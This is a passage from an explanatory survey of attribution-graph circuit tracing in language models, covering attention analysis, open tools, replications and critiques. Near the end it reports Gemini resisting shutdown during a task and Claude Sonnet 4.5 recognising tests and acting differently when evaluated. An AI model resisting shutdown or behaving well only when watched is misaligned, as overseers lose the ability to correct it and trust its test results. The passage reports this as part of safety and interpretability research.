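The method works best on short prompts whose answer depends on a single token. The team had not scaled it beyond about a hundred tokens, and long chains of internal steps produced graphs that were too complicated or had lost too much information. The method also fails on some very short prompts, because the important step lies in the attention pattern, which the method holds fixed.

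Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, so the model copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not to another. On this prompt, the new method reveals less than older ones, which researchers had already used to explain this step in much smaller models. In those models, attention goes to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt".

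The omission is more serious when the model has to choose an answer. The team asked the model when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model picked 1945. The researchers searched manually and found three features that were active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers could only guess how the features directed attention.

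On a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the team could not trace what caused the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which makes it hard to explain why a model did not do something, for example why it did not refuse a disguised request for bomb-making instructions sooner. Features can be too specific as well. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

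### Adding attention to the graphs

Four months after the two papers came out, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to explain attention patterns. An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own pattern. For position q, a head gives every available position k a score, then converts the scores into shares of attention. In a standard attention layer, the score is

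score(q, k) = x_qᵀ · W · x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a matrix that the head has learned. The researchers break each residual stream into features, plus an offset and an error. Multiplying out the expression then gives a separate term for each pair of features:

a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ · W · v_j)

Here, feature i is active at position q and feature j at position k. A feature's activity is a, and its direction in the residual stream is v. The pairs of features with the largest terms did most to raise or lower the score. The team also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so a reader can trace an edge to the heads behind it and then to the relevant pairs.

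That second calculation required a different kind of graph. Information can travel between distant layers through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of a CLT, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This meant giving up the linear steps through MLP layers, which had been a main reason for using transcoders. Some edges may therefore be harder to interpret or hold only for that prompt.

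This method let the team explain the "Aunt Sally" prompt in two steps. At the first "Sally", attention heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that come before names. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and bring "Sally" forward. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the score calculation in 3–10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts.

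In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features at all times, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a question of this type. The researchers tested this account by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to a wrong option, and the results supported it. It is still only partly clear how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph connects the "correct answer" features to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the details.

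The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism when the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, then whether it is red. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did so when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the colour of a banana and then compared it with the colour in the question, as they had thought it might. The earlier graphs could not have shown the difference between the two sets of heads, because they combined the contributions of all heads into a single edge.

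Explaining one score does not explain the whole pattern, because every position competes with the others for a share of attention. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at the other positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. An explanation from one prompt may also mislead readers about what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a large collection of text, and used it to re-examine the head that had selected the answer "B". None of the passages on which the head was most active was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to have the broader role of finding content that earlier layers had marked as relevant and copying it. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test.

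Another head had at least three unrelated roles. It connected the parts of long words, connected the parts of years, and helped measure the length of a line. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, but the head attended strongly between them only for years up to 1986, a limit that individual examples did not suggest.

Luger and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet know how to break an attention layer into simple units. Transcoders do this, imperfectly, for MLP layers. A head may have several roles or share one with other heads, and some roles may be too complex to describe with a few features. Other researchers still use the original approach. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, hold attention patterns fixed.

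## The open tools, outside tests and the reception

To draw an attribution graph, researchers need a model's weights and transcoders trained on its activity. Anthropic keeps both private for Claude, so outsiders cannot trace new prompts through it. The software Anthropic has released lets them apply the method to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### The library and the website

The main tool is circuit-tracer, a Python library that Anthropic released on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research connected the library to its website, Neuronpedia, where visitors can look up the features of open models. The first release covered two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

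A user enters a prompt and receives a graph. Clicking on a feature shows the passages on which it is most active. The user can label features, group them into supernodes and share the result. The library also supports interventions. The display is the one Ameisen and colleagues had built and released for their own graphs.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reported in *circuit-tracer*, a BlackboxNLP workshop paper, that the library worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open tools for this kind of analysis had worked only on models with up to 2 billion. Memory was the main obstacle, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library therefore leaves part of them on disk until it needs them, and Gemma-2-2B fits on a graphics card with 15 GB of memory.

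Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the website by 13 June 2025. The site also displays the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from the companion paper, but visitors can only browse those.

Decode Research's *Releases* page dates version 0.5.0 of the library to 18 April 2026. This version supports transcoders that keep a fixed number of the most active features, including a set for Llama-3 8B. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which a developer maintains from a copy of the code, also lists transcoders for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and for Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Alternatives to the library include *CLT-Forge* and a library from the research group EleutherAI.

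### Findings that held up on other models

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. The graph again contained Texas features between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers set the Texas features to minus four times their usual activity and California features to ten times theirs, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%.

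The swap had worked better in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a much smaller injection. Gemma therefore also uses the two-step route, but the features control its answer less fully, perhaps because Gemma relies on the route less or because the CLT captures less of it.

The researchers also repeated a result about language. Gemma normally completes the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays" with "baloncesto" (basketball). When the researchers suppressed the features for Spanish, it continued in English and still wrote about basketball. This supports the companion paper's finding that a model can represent a concept separately from the language of its answer.

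These experiments covered a new model, but the team was not fully independent, because Lindsey and Ameisen co-wrote the library paper. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a broader comparison in a joint report, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own implementation of the method. The graphs from the different versions were generally sensible, with some missing pieces and some features that nobody could interpret.

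Goodfire's test case was the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11. The graph showed several rough rules. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another promoted even numbers whenever the first year was odd, which does not help with the task. Earlier researchers had described a more general mechanism in the same model. The transcoder's sparsity penalty may partly explain why the rules were so narrow.

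Addition raises the same problem. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with operations resembling trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that each respond to particular combinations of numbers. Hanna, Owen Lewis and Ameisen, who wrote this part of the joint report, conclude that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces. This qualifies the companion paper's account of 36+59, because the two paths in its graph may be fragments of a more regular procedure that a graph for one prompt cannot show.

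The joint report also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2, using 260 prompts. CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically better. The researchers then trained one per-layer variant further to bring its replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The mismatch between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs did not become more complete, as the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

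### Planning in smaller models

Outside researchers have tested the rhyme experiment more closely than any other finding in the companion paper. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Claude 3.5 Haiku met both conditions in the rabbit couplet.

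Hanna and Ameisen looked for both kinds in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In a simple task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because the next word should be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and setting such features to zero caused more mistakes. Multiplying such features by five greatly improved the answers of models that had failed. This is good evidence of planning one word ahead.

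Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 opening lines and asked each model for a second line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. In its graphs, the rhyme had little influence on most of the second line. Near the end, features that track the approaching line break made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

The researchers then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they carried the rhyme forward. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered second line, then asked the model to finish each with the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both lines, so the altered line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original.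 A few graphs contained features for a specific word, such as "night" before "in the night", which may be an early form of planning for short phrases.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the planned word worked only at the line break before the second line. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six CLTs in seven combinations. The change had no effect on the rhyme at any line break and was most effective at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme. Even there, only two of the seven combinations gave the injected word a substantial probability, 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

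Since these prompts already contained most of the final line, the model had little left to plan. Jacopin also stopped the prompt at the line break and let the model write the whole line. With one Gemma CLT, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

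The most informative experiment used no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied Gemma's entire internal state at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference small enough to be chance. A missing or badly labelled feature cannot explain this result, which is strong evidence that Gemma-2-2B does not settle the rhyme at the line break.

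It is much weaker evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin takes to be hundreds of times larger. He treats his findings as a limit on how far the original result generalises, not as a refutation. He also selected features by the words they promote instead of tracing them in a graph, because he found no suitable graph software for these CLTs on consumer hardware. But circuit-tracer supports CLTs for the same Gemma and Llama models, so researchers with more memory may be able to repeat the original experiment more closely.

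### How far to trust a selected example

The early reception was often warm. On publication day, Simon Willison singled out the shared circuits for English, French and Chinese in his blog entry *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, calling them a hint of "an intriguing level of generalization". Specialists at other organisations made a more detailed case for the method. In the joint report, Lindsey, Nanda and Tom McGrath argue that mechanisms inside a model are often too surprising to guess in advance. Researchers can design an experiment for a mechanism they already suspect, but they can use attribution graphs to find possible mechanisms nobody had thought to test. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath consider the existing tools good enough to answer many important questions, despite their flaws.

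A common worry is that a convincing diagram may depend on which examples and features the researchers selected. In one Qwen model, Jacopin found that replacing a single injected feature with another that seemed equally suitable changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even the larger increase brought the probability to only about 0.9%, so a ratio alone can make a weak effect look dramatic. He criticises published experiments, including the rhyme experiment at the line break, for relying on one hand-picked feature without reporting how much the result varies with the choice of feature.

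The criticism applies less strongly to the companion paper as a whole, because the team fixed its labels in advance and also tested a random sample of poems. But the team still selected the cases it published, and outsiders cannot draw a new sample from Claude. In the joint report, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe graphs as sources of hypotheses that need further experiments, a more modest role than the phrase "tracing the thoughts" suggests.

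Automation could reduce the dependence on personal judgement. Neuronpedia already uses language models to label features, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features into supernodes with less human work. But automatic labels can depend on which evidence the labelling model receives. Lin describes a Gemma feature that one method explained as a mixture of places, political words and code. A newer method, which also uses the words a feature promotes, labelled it "cities".

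### Whether tracing mechanisms helps safety

A more basic objection is that even accurate graphs would be a poor use of research effort. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which scientists rarely explain by following every small part. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they reason that if a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much simpler one. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

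Hendrycks and Hiscott also list interpretability methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders and pictures of what single neurons respond to. They call the returns "roughly nonexistent". They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers can use these patterns to make a model more honest, for example, without tracing each step of its computation.

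Their list doesn't include attribution graphs, which had appeared seven weeks earlier. The argument about compression is strongest against the hope of explaining a whole model. A graph of a single output can be useful without being complete, as a medical test can. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath draw on biology to reach the opposite conclusion, since biologists study molecules, organisms and ecosystems with different tools and need all of them. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an auditor has to know which prompts to trace.

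Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to doubt the value of sparse autoencoders after testing whether they help detect harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They compared autoencoder features with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise a concept in a model's activations. The probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A classifier using about 20 autoencoder features learned the training examples but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on dialogues closed only about half the gap.

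The team gave this research lower priority and thought related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform the field soon. The experiment did not test attribution graphs, though. It involved detecting harmful requests, for which researchers can collect labelled examples, whereas graphs are meant for cases in which nobody knows what to look for.

The team made that distinction itself in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. It gave up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and recommended trying the simplest method first on a concrete safety problem. When Google's Gemini resisted being shut down during a mathematics task, for example, the researchers read its written reasoning, found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and solved the problem with a clearer prompt. Yet the team also counted implicit planning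 among the field's real discoveries and recommended attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs. It objects mainly to spending effort on complicated methods before simpler ones have failed.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of the post, one commenter criticized the change of direction, arguing that major scientific advances usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller, practical steps. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should continue with basic science but thinks too many already prefer it.

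### Later use at Anthropic and elsewhere

DeepMind's team illustrated its approach with a case from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

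The team obtained this direction, called a steering vector, from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited the case as evidence for simple methods. The lead contributor to the companion paper had thus turned to a much simpler tool for a practical audit. But the two tools have different uses, since steering changed the model's behaviour without explaining how the model recognised a test. Steering also leaves some doubt about the 8%, because the vector itself could have encouraged misaligned behaviour, although DeepMind's team thought this unlikely.

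Besides the method for explaining attention, Anthropic published a short "circuit vignette" in August 2025, in which Isaac Kauvar examined how a persona changes the model's response. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, produced graphs that include attention, which Neuronpedia added in 2026. Despite its doubts, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models.

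By November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed Circuit Tracer next to several newer tools. One of them, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues, translates a model's internal activity directly into text. Another, the Jacobian Lens, comes from a team led by Gurnee, a core contributor to both 2025 papers.
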